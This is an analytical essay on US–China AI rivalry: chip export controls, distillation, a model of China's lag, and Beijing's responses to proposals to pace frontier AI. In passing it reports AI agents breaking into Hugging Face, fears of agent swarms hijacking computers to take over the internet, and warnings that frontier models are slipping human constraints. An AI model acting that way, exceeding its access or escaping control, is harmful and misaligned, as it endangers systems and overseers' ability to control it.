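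A week later, in a conciliatory move, China extended the suspension of its December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, although sales for military use remain forbidden. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a researcher at a MOFCOM think tank called this "continued goodwill". The extension was for two months, compared with a year for the earlier suspension, so Beijing can bring the ban back soon if the trade talks fail.

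This restraint has several possible explanations. Beijing may have valued the truce more than a quick response, and the suspended measures gave it something to threaten in January. It may also mind chip restrictions less than it used to, since it has been keeping Nvidia chips out itself. China could still respond later. In 2022 and 2023 it took months to do so, although it had fewer tools then.

### Do controls provoke China or buy time?

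Critics argue that the controls invite Chinese retaliation and speed up the growth of a separate Chinese technology industry. The retaliation is well documented. In 2022 China had no rare earth licensing aimed at the United States and no rule that applied to foreign-made goods. By the end of 2025 it had both, and it had used the licensing to obtain American concessions.

Jin and colleagues provide evidence for the second effect. They studied how often developers forked software projects related to large language models, meaning that they made their own copies to work on. Around major American policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per Chinese project and 0.012 per American one. The difference, about one extra fork of each Chinese project every eight weeks, was largest around export controls on computing power. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that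 need less computing power, such as compressing models. Jin and colleagues interpret this as a turn to open AI systems that no foreign supplier can take away.

The evidence from Jin and colleagues is suggestive at best. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the October 2022 controls and set off a rush into language models in China, which would have raised the number of forks anyway. Both countries were also promoting open-source AI before the controls tightened, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. Chinese companies may also publish their models as a cheap way to win users from better-funded American rivals. The shift towards efficient methods is easier to attribute to the controls, since a chip shortage gives researchers an obvious reason to look for ways to use fewer chips.

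Supporters of the controls reply that China would have sought self-reliance anyway, so the controls added little to its motivation and took away chips it badly needed. The Chinese chip market gives them good evidence. Four years after the first controls, Chinese chips still can't match the H200 in some respects, even though it isn't Nvidia's newest chip. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which China can't legally import, sell there for more than twenty million yuan. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. If Chinese substitutes were nearly as good, companies wouldn't pay such prices or have to plan around the ban.

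The case for deterrence is weaker than the case for buying time. A threat deters if the other side can avoid it by behaving differently, but the October 2022 controls set no condition that China could meet to have them lifted. Trump's October 2025 threat of a 100% tariff implied one, and China suspended its rare earth rules within a month. But the United States gave up the affiliates rule at the same time, so China's threat worked at least as well as Trump's. China's threat also had limits, because its suspended rare earth rules didn't stop Washington from tightening its controls again with the November 2026 rule.

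Whether the controls help the United States more than they harm it depends partly on timing. They deny China chips now, while the main harm would come later, if the controls turn Chinese chipmakers into serious competitors. The case for the controls is therefore stronger if the most dangerous AI systems are a few years away than if the competition will last decades. Rare earths complicate this comparison, because China can retaliate immediately by restricting their export.

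The two effects can occur together. China's record since 2022 is consistent with American chip controls having made advanced chips scarcer in China and strengthened the companies trying to replace them, while Beijing learned to use export controls of its own. A common proposal for making an American slowdown safe is to tighten the chip controls at the same time. China would then face both an American domestic rule and an export restriction, and judging by the past four years, it would respond to the export restriction.

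## How far China's pace depends on America's

An American slowdown could slow Chinese AI even if Beijing did nothing, because Chinese developers use American research and models. If American companies improved their models more slowly, Chinese developers would have less new research to read, weaker models to distil and fewer proven methods to imitate. Chinese developers also use American chips, but a rule limiting AI development within the United States would not reduce their access to them. It might free some up, since American companies that trained less would need fewer chips.

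### Published research and working examples

The effect of published research is the hardest to measure, partly because it runs in both directions. Jin and colleagues report that China publishes more AI research than any other country, and that companies in each country refer to the other's models in their papers, with only a modest preference for their own. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow AI alone, credits Chinese laboratories with several techniques now central to American models. Leading American developers publish little about how they train their best models, so China would probably lose few published methods if those companies slowed.

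A leading developer can also show others what is worth trying without publishing its methods. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid most of its reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which had similar abilities. DeepSeek had to work out much of the training on its own, and may have started before o1 came out, but after September it knew that the approach worked. That knowledge is very useful to a company short of chips, because it can avoid using them on ideas that fail. Nobody seems to have measured how many months this saves. DeepSeek then published its own method, which American developers could study.

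### Distillation

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the developer can also see the stronger model's reasoning, it can train on that too. Distillation is much cheaper than paying experts to write examples or letting a model find good solutions by trial and error.

American companies say that Chinese developers distill their models on a large scale. In September 2026, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, and OpenAI said that users connected to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. Anthropic had argued in May that Washington should curb distillation and tighten chip controls to secure a commanding lead by 2028. The accusations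 may well be true, but both companies compete with Moonshot and would benefit from such measures.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much distillation helps. If each exchange were 2,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), 23 million exchanges would total 46 billion tokens, a tiny share of the tens of trillions that large models learn from. But distilled answers could be a large share of the examples used to teach a model to reason and use tools, and much recent progress has come from that training.

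Better evidence comes from the delays reported after OpenAI and Anthropic made distillation harder. Zhipu planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed that date. A source quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. One of Constantin's sources said safeguards also slowed Moonshot, which began distilling models from Google and Meta instead. If these unnamed sources are right, making distillation harder can help delay a leading Chinese model, but two American companies can't stop distillation while other companies' models are easier to copy.

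Test results are harder to interpret. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did so badly on hacking tests. If American models refuse to help with hacking, a model trained on their answers would learn little about it. But Moonshot might instead have put less work into hacking, and Zhipu, which American companies also accuse of distillation, has done much better. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on a hacking index described in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162).

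DeepSeek's V4 has a similarly uneven record. It looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind on a wider set. V4 almost matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on a well-known set of science questions (90% against 91%) but scored 46% against 63% on a partly secret test of abstract reasoning. Training on another model's answers or preparing for famous tests could produce this pattern.

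### Chips and rented computing

Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that China "meaningfully lags only on compute" and that its main weakness is its ability to make enough AI chips at home. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed to sell in China within American limits. Other chips arrive illegally. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

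Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries without importing them. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) relays a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. Quartz (2026) reports that the Commerce Department reminded exporters in May 2026 that American rules already required a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. But a Chinese company could still rent chips in a data centre that someone else owned.

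The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this arrangement. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, describes its purpose as stopping companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works:

- **Licence requirement:** Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
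- **Threshold:** Computing power is significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
- **Existing customers:** A data centre that already provides this much must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or risk losing access to future chips.
- **Likely routes:** Most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, unless they are going to companies with American headquarters.

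The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s, according to KIberblick. Running at 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Biden's order required companies to report a training run. So a Chinese company can still rent enough computing power to run a model or train a small one, but not enough to train a very large one in a reasonable time.

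Moonshot is especially exposed because it trains its models on rented computers abroad. If it loses that access entirely, it expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to people quoted in The Business Times. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, would then arrive around the middle of 2027. The rule could also push Zhipu's GLM-5.5 into 2027, although Zhipu is less exposed because it has started using its own data centre with Chinese chips.

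Moonshot's estimate is a worst-case forecast. The rule allows licences and does not cover smaller rentals. Moonshot is already looking for more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, Constantin reports. The total effect on China is also unknown, because BIS did not say how much computing power Chinese companies were renting (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026). Still, the rule suggests that an export restriction could slow some Chinese developers within months, regardless of how fast American models advance.

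### An illustrative model of the lag

The more China's pace depends on America's, the longer an American lead would survive an American slowdown. The model below illustrates this with assumed numbers. It measures progress in months at the present American pace. Both countries start at that pace, with China eight months behind, and then the United States halves its pace.

Let *s* be the share of China's speed that follows America's. When America's speed halves to 0.5, that share halves too and the rest stays the same, so China's new speed is (1 − s) + 0.5s. The gap shrinks each month by the difference between the two speeds, which is 0.5 × (1 − s). Dividing the starting gap of eight by that figure gives the number of months until the two countries are level.

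| Share of China's speed that follows America's | China's new speed | Months until the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 16 |
| 20% | 0.9 | 20 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 27 |
| 60% | 0.7 | 40 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 80 |
| 100% | 0.5 | Never |

The United States gains much more time if China's pace depends heavily on America's than if it depends moderately. Raising the dependence from 0% to 40% adds 11 months, while raising it from 60% to 80% adds 40 months.

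Even if none of China's progress depended on America's, America would lose six months of its lead by working at half pace for a year, and would still be two months ahead. The share of China's progress that depends on America's therefore matters more for a long slowdown than for one of a few months.

The model is too simple in at least two ways. One is that it assumes China feels an American slowdown immediately, although Chinese developers would still have eight months of earlier American progress to absorb. Suppose they depend entirely on American progress and always follow eight months later. They would keep their full speed for the first eight months, while the Americans made only four months' worth of progress. After that both would move at half pace, and the gap would stay at four months' worth of progress instead of eight.

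The model also assumes that China keeps gaining from American work until the two are level, when there would be nothing left to copy. At a share of 60%, China's own work gives it a speed of 0.4, below the slowed American pace of 0.5, so China could get very close but could not pull ahead unless its own work sped up.

Export restrictions would change the result. If a shortage of computing power halved the speed of China's own work while the United States halved its pace, China's overall speed would be 0.5, whatever share of its progress depends on America's, and the gap would stay at eight months. Moonshot's forecast would mean such a halving for one company if each release brought the same improvement as before, but a company that releases half as often may improve its models more each time.

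### What is known about the true share

Chinese models have trailed American ones by a fairly steady lag, as one would expect if China follows America. Epoch AI found that the lag has averaged seven months since 2023, and every model at the frontier in that period was American. If the two countries' progress were unrelated, the lag would more likely have grown or shrunk a lot. However, developers in both countries also benefited from better chips, growing investment and shared research, so they could have advanced together even if American progress didn't cause China's.

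Whether the lag has recently grown or shrunk depends on the measure. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best models overall, and in May 2026 it put the average since January at four months. In hacking, the British government's AI Security Institute found that the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*. These estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but the open-weight models the British institute tested were Chinese.

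A better test of whether Chinese progress follows American progress may be under way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation. If Chinese progress follows American progress, it should speed up too and the lag should stay about the same; otherwise, the lag should grow. But the best Chinese models of autumn 2026 roughly match American ones from the spring, before the acceleration, so any growth in the lag would not show up until about early 2027. By then, the new limits on rented computing may have slowed some Chinese developers, which would make the result hard to interpret.

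China's technical record suggests that well under 100% of its pace depends on America's. CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. Across all seven, V4's cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. In November 2026 Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters.

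Chinese developers also get help from people outside their companies. Jin and colleagues found that when outsiders adapt an open-weight model, the best adapted versions repeatedly match or beat the official version of the same size, though the advantage shrinks as models get larger. This help would continue during an American slowdown.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that in Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3 scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the benchmarks, so they probably favor its model. Kimi K3 may also owe some of its ability to distillation, so its scores don't show how much of that ability came from Moonshot's own work.

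The true share is therefore probably well above zero and well below 100%, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise estimate. *America First* relies on a rough estimate by the AI researcher Gavin Leech and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model derives from public American ones. The most direct method would be to train the same model with and without outputs from American models and compare the results. Only the Chinese developers know enough about their training data to do this properly, and they have little reason to publish what they find.

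### Pacing without a treaty

Some Americans say that China would overtake the United States if it slowed down, and also that Chinese companies stay close behind by copying American models. *America First* points out that these claims seem to conflict. If Chinese progress depends on American models, slowing American development might slow AI everywhere, without a treaty with Beijing or inspectors in Chinese data centres. The essay calls this speculation and says better evidence is needed before anyone relies on it.

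Amodei's plan depends less on China following. It begins with independent evaluators working inside each company, then adds limits that companies in democratic countries would agree on with their governments' support, and finally seeks coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order, and he thinks coordinated pacing could preserve the American lead. However, if the democracies acted before reaching an agreement with China, the share in the model above would help determine how long they could safely wait.

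The main objection is that the share would fall as China caught up. A company that is eight months behind saves money by copying, while one that has nearly caught up must do more of its own research. Suppose the share is 60% until China has closed half the gap, which takes 20 months, and then falls to 20%. The other half takes only 10 months, so the lead disappears after 30 months instead of 40. Chinese companies would also have more reason to explore new methods once first place was within reach.

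Self-improving AI strengthens this objection. If American progress sped up in 2026 because the models became good enough to help with research, Chinese models might speed up China's progress in the same way once they reach that level. At the present lag, they would get there within about a year, even if the American frontier had slowed in the meantime.

Leading is harder than following, especially with few chips. A leader has to run the experiments that fail, and AI systems that do research need a great deal of computing power. China might therefore slow down if it no longer had an American example to follow. This makes export restrictions important to the case for America pacing its AI development alone, although they would also be the part of such a policy most likely to bring retaliation.

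Curbs on distillation could lengthen or shorten the time China takes to close the gap during an American slowdown. In the model, 60% of China's speed follows America's, and here half of that share is assumed to come from distillation. If American companies block distillation and Chinese developers can't replace it, China's speed during the slowdown falls from 0.7 to 0.55, and the gap takes 160 months to close. If Chinese developers fully replace it with their own work, only 30% of their speed still follows America's, and the gap closes in 23 months. Moonshot reportedly switched to Google's and Meta's models, which suggests that, for now, developers would rather find another model to copy.

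### Slower training, later release and withheld weights

An American rule that slowed training would, over time, mean that American companies had fewer new methods to publish, weaker models for Chinese developers to distil and fewer successes for them to imitate. A rule that only delayed releases would let American companies keep improving their models in private. Chinese developers would get access to those models later, but the models would be just as good.

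A release delay would also distort the measured gap. If American companies held back every new model for three months but kept training at full speed, the American lead in public models would soon appear to fall from eight months to five, even though neither country's ability to train models had changed. If Chinese progress depended entirely on public American models, Chinese releases would later slip by three months too, and the measured lead would return to eight months. Opponents could easily mistake the temporary fall for proof that the rule had let China catch up.

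Withholding a model's weights has a narrower effect. Most leading American models are already closed, and a developer can distil one through an ordinary paid service without having the weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that withholding delays only those who have no other way to get a similar capability. Those ways include independent research, theft, distillation and a competitor's release. Each has some chance of succeeding in a given year, and the chances add up.

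Suppose a Chinese developer working alone would need 12 months on average to match a withheld American model, a rate of one success per year. If distillation and competitors' releases each add half a success per year, the total rate is two per year and the average wait is six months. Blocking distillation alone lowers the rate to 1.5 and lengthens the wait to eight months. Any single barrier has a limited effect because the developer can still use the other routes.

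Holding back one model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, evidently did little to stop Chinese developers from approaching its abilities. They had little chance to distil it because Anthropic kept it from general release, yet by October Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was only five points behind it on the hacking index that Mantell and Stewart describe. Zhipu could have learned instead from GPT-5.5, which dates from the same month as Mythos Preview.

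Amodei's version of pacing could work in either way. It gives companies time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators time to confirm that they are, without halting training. If a company could train its next model during those checks, the main effect would be later releases. If it had to finish the checks first, each generation would start later, and China would have less to learn from at every stage.

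## How the two governments signal, and how China answered the 2026 slowdown proposals

Amodei's plan ends with coordination between Washington and Beijing, so each government would have to judge whether the other meant what it said about slowing down. Beijing's answer to his September 2026 essay looked like a flat refusal. How much we can learn from it depends on who gave it, which parts of the essay they rejected, and whether they lost anything by saying it.

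### Two ways to make a promise believable

A bluffing government can make the same statements as a sincere one. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon argued that a rival learns something only from statements and acts by which a bluffer would lose too much. He called one kind tying hands, in which a leader makes a commitment that is easy to keep but damaging to break, such as a public pledge that voters or colleagues would punish him for dropping. The other is sinking costs, which means accepting a loss at the start whether or not he follows through. The usual example is moving troops to a border. An AI developer sinks costs by delaying a training run, because it can't get the lost months back.

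Fearon's reasoning about threats also applies to promises of restraint. The payoffs from the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma described earlier can show how, if we assume that the United States will race unless it believes that China will slow. A Chinese government that fears AI enough to be in the stag hunt scores 0 if both countries slow and −20 if both race, so it gains 20 by being believed. A government that thinks the danger is small, and so is in the prisoner's dilemma, would make the same promise and then race alone, scoring 5 instead of −10, a gain of 15. A sunk cost between 15 and 20 would tell the two governments apart, because only the one that fears AI would accept it.

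Tying hands can work even if the United States never learns whether it faces the more or the less frightened government. If breaking the promise brings a penalty of more than 5, the less frightened government also does better by keeping its word, which yields 0, than by racing alone, which yields 5 minus the penalty. Tying hands also sacrifices less, since a government that keeps its promise suffers no penalty. Fearon similarly found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although with threats this also makes war more likely.

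Congress, the courts and voters can penalize an American president for breaking a public commitment, but Xi faces no election and no free press. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss has argued that Beijing can still commit itself to a position by allowing nationalist protests, which are risky to stop without a foreign concession. That method can help a government look firm, but it would do little to make a promise of restraint credible, because the same nationalists would be angrier about a concession to the United States than about a broken promise to slow down.

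### Whose words count in Beijing

Chinese statements about AI come from people with very different authority. The table ranks them from highest to lowest.

| Source | Example from 2026 | What it is good evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's speeches and Politburo texts | Xi in Shanghai, 17 July | The line that officials have to follow |
| Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal | Article on AI governance, 16 November | How the Party explains that line to its own officials |
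| Ministries | Foreign Ministry, 14 September | One ministry's position in its own field |
| State media | Global Times editorial, 13 September | Arguments that Beijing is content to see in print |
| Advisers and scholars | Gao Wen in Hong Kong, 2 December | The range of advice that officials hear |

Xi's most important statement on AI in 2026 was his speech at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The first of his four points was about openness and innovation. In the second, on safety, he said that governments should take AI's risks very seriously, build systems of law, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, prevent misuse, and ensure that AI "always" remains under human control. At the April 2025 Politburo session, he had asked only for AI that was safe, reliable and controllable. The new wording is a little stronger and specifies that humans should have control.

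Other documents then repeated the sentence, including TC260's September framework. *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (张洪石, 2026), a People's Daily article of 1 December by the head of a provincial academy, quotes it in full as the "fundamental guidance" for policy. Such repetition shows that officials treat the sentence as settled, but each further repetition adds little information. Lower-ranking texts are more informative where they go beyond what Xi said.

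A high-ranking text isn't necessarily candid or precise. Xi's formula forbids nothing specific, so a company could double its computing power every six months while telling regulators that its models were under control. A text's authority also depends on where it appears. Qiushi's website publishes staff commentary and reprints that carry less weight than the printed journal, though foreign reports sometimes treat them as equivalent.

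### Whose words count in Washington

The American ranking is harder to use because the people near the top contradict one another in public. The president can sign orders and negotiate with Xi, but Trump cancelled the AI order in May and signed a version of it twelve days later. Only Congress can pass a national law that would outlast him. Cabinet secretaries speak for the president, but he can override what they say. The companies have the least formal authority and can bind only themselves, but only they can slow a training run immediately.

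A Chinese official who wants to know whether the United States intends to slow its AI development can therefore find several answers. In September 2026, all of them appeared within about four days.

### The week of the first essay

Relations over AI were already tense when the essay appeared. A few days earlier, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. MOFCOM replied on 9 September. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a normal technique that American companies use too, and said the accusation was more proof that Washington was pursuing "technological hegemony". The spokesperson said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies, but was willing to hold the AI dialogue that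 the two presidents had agreed on.

**On Saturday, 12 September,** Amodei published the essay. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, whatever its competitors did.

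The passages on China were much less conciliatory. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", but that global pacing would need China's cooperation. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines for making them, and to stop both smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. He expected these measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. The essay combined a domestic slowdown, tighter export restrictions and an eventual offer of talks.

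OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, later endorsed the call for pacing.

The Global Times, a nationalist newspaper under the People's Daily, was the first to respond, on Sunday, 13 September. Its editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its true purpose was to curb Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The newspaper also interviewed three experts for *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, thought it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who had once worked with Amodei, said that an AI company gains political importance and a higher valuation if people believe its technology will decide the future of civilisation.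 Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed to Anthropic's competition from Chinese open-weight models.

The same day, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published his own essay on the dangers of AI. According to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026), he listed six main risks, including one to the security of the political regime. Chen is very unlikely to have written it in reply to Amodei's essay, which had been out for only a few hours.

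Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He was willing to have "guardrails" but compared AI's critics to "very negative forces" describing things that would never happen. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress would not lead on AI safety and called losing the American edge a national security threat. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't slow down too.

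The Foreign Ministry was the first ministry to reply, at its regular press conference on Monday, 14 September. Asked about the essay, spokesman Guo Jiakun said that all countries should develop AI together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He did not discuss whether frontier training should slow, or say what China would do if American developers slowed theirs. TC260 published the third edition of its safety framework the same day.

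MOFCOM seems not to have answered Amodei. Stan wrote that the ministry had called Amodei's essay "further proof" of American hegemony, but the words closely match the ministry's statement of 9 September. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reported that statement the same evening as a reply to the American agencies, three days before Amodei published his essay. The mistake makes the ministry's reply in a dispute over distillation look like its judgment on pacing.

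**Tuesday and Wednesday, 15 and 16 September.** Johnson went further, saying that a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that AI laboratories should be accountable for what they create but that the United States had to stay ahead. Chinese experts told the Global Times that the two American camps wanted the same thing (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). One of them, the industry analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that "no company will actually slow down." By 21 September, Trump had also called the fear of human extinction a "hoax".

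### What Beijing rejected

Chinese commentators distrusted the author before he wrote the essay. In May, Anthropic had published a paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI and should stop making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), a June response by staff at the Chinese science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed". Anthropic also refuses to serve companies majority-owned from China, wherever they are, as Chhabra told the Senate. Beijing was probably less likely to welcome a proposal from Anthropic than from almost any other American developer.

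The Global Times could quote American investors and magazines that also questioned Amodei's motives, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public. But a self-interested author can still be right about the danger, and Xiao's point about open-weight competition doesn't address whether AI systems might escape control.

The chip controls gave Beijing a more substantial reason to refuse. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by ABC News, asked what cooperation on frontier safety would consist of if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. Amodei could answer that the controls make it safe for a country to slow down first, but he also said they would widen the American lead. To Beijing, that looks like a request to fall further behind and then sign an agreement that makes the gap permanent.

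That objection goes beyond chips. *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) quotes Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, who said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and has spent years narrowing the gap. According to the same article, some analysts already consider the chip controls a form of pacing that the United States imposes on China alone. Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University, similarly said in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing advantages.

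A plan to slow down while widening the gap would also make staying second worse for China. In the stag hunt described earlier, that was enough to end mutual restraint unless China received something in return.

### What Beijing shares

Gabriel Wagner, who researches Chinese AI governance, saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. He cited the new edition of China's official safety framework, which covers AI agents, hacking by frontier models and recursive self-improvement. Two of these are among Amodei's main worries.

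The website of the Party journal Qiushi had made part of the same argument on 24 July, in a commentary on the same incident, the Hugging Face break-in. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026) compares the agents to an examinee who climbs out of the exam room and searches the teacher's office for the answers. It treats loss of control as a real risk and calls on the world's leading developers to proceed "prudently". But it also insists that refusing to develop AI must never be the response, and it blames the American preference for letting the market decide.

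The common ground is narrower at the Ministry of State Security, where the minister, Chen Yixin, was mostly worried about what people could do with AI. He warned that hostile use of AI could endanger political, institutional and ideological security, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). His first concern was social stability, which deepfakes and influence operations could undermine, and his second was cyberthreats. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) notes that he didn't mention human extinction. AsiaOne reports that he named Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI hacking model as threats to Chinese infrastructure. These concerns give him a reason to want slower American AI, but also a reason to want Chinese models that can match it.

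The two sides disagree more about methods than about dangers. China has not proposed evaluators who work permanently inside AI companies. Its standards let developers hire outside assessors and anticipate outside testing of open-weight models, but a tester who receives a finished model learns little about how quickly the next one is being developed. Wagner's observation is therefore best read as being about what the two sides fear, and it doesn't show that they would accept the same limits.

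### Qiushi's warning and the Hong Kong forum

The most authoritative Chinese text on the subject that autumn was *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), which appeared in the printed edition of Qiushi on 16 November. Its strongest passage goes well beyond Xi's speech. It warns that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, which could threaten human survival. An expert commentary on the CAC's website had mentioned such a threat before, but it has much less standing than an article in the Party's main journal.

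The Qiushi article agrees with Amodei that technology keeps advancing faster than people can govern it. It proposes speeding up governance rather than slowing the technology until safety work catches up, as Amodei would. It calls for better tools for finding flaws, tracing risks and responding to emergencies, so that innovation and risk control can advance together. It also calls for safety red lines that nobody may cross, but doesn't specify any.

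Qiushi also blames "individual countries" for repeated rounds of chip export controls, and says the resulting loss of trust has made it hard to work together on military AI and joint risk assessment. It suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Limits on frontier training would presumably be among the last subjects addressed.

On 27 November Qiushi's website ran an excerpt that included the warning about survival but none of the proposals. The excerpt promoted the original article, so it doesn't show that concern had grown in the eleven days between them.

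Three days later Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It outlined an American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new capabilities, and an American safety body could block unsafe jumps. Amodei still regarded a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wanted to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he praised the new incident hotline between the two governments.

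Amodei also said that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. The company was using the time to protect the model's weights, clean up training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. In an essay the same day, Altman said that OpenAI had also slowed its internal development, "at a real competitive cost".

Senior Chinese advisers responded at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount." Gong Ke, head of a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than a few chief executives. He suggested treating AI like civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. *China's AI Experts Reject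 US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays the South China Morning Post's account of the discussion.

Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives, an exception that could matter more than his slogan. An AI that substantially redesigns its successor might well fit that description, and Amodei's proposed speed limits target the same process. The panel agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement. Its moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, warned that developers might not know in advance when a model would cross the boundaries they had set. That makes Gao's exception difficult to apply, because a regulator who can't tell beforehand which systems are dangerous has to restrict either too many or too few.

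Gong's comparison also leaves room for more regulation than it first suggests. Aviation authorities certify an aircraft before it carries passengers and can ground a whole fleet after a crash. A similar system for AI would strictly control release and use, as China already does to a large extent, but leave developers free to design the next model as fast as they liked.

None of these men can commit the government to a policy. Their remarks show that influential Chinese experts oppose a general slowdown, and that at least one would accept a limit on a particular kind of system.

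### Which signals were costly

Fearon's test sorts these statements quite differently from a ranking by authority.

| Statement or act | What it would cost to be insincere | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's words on human control, July | Little, because they are too vague to break | Safety |
| MOFCOM's threat over distillation, 9 September | Some, since doing nothing would weaken later threats | Retaliation |
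| Foreign Ministry and Global Times replies, September | Nothing | Rejection of the essay |
| Trump's and Johnson's remarks, September | Little | Staying ahead |
| Anthropic's outside evaluators | Some, because they could report a broken promise | Restraint by one company |
| Qiushi's warning about survival, November | Little | Safety |
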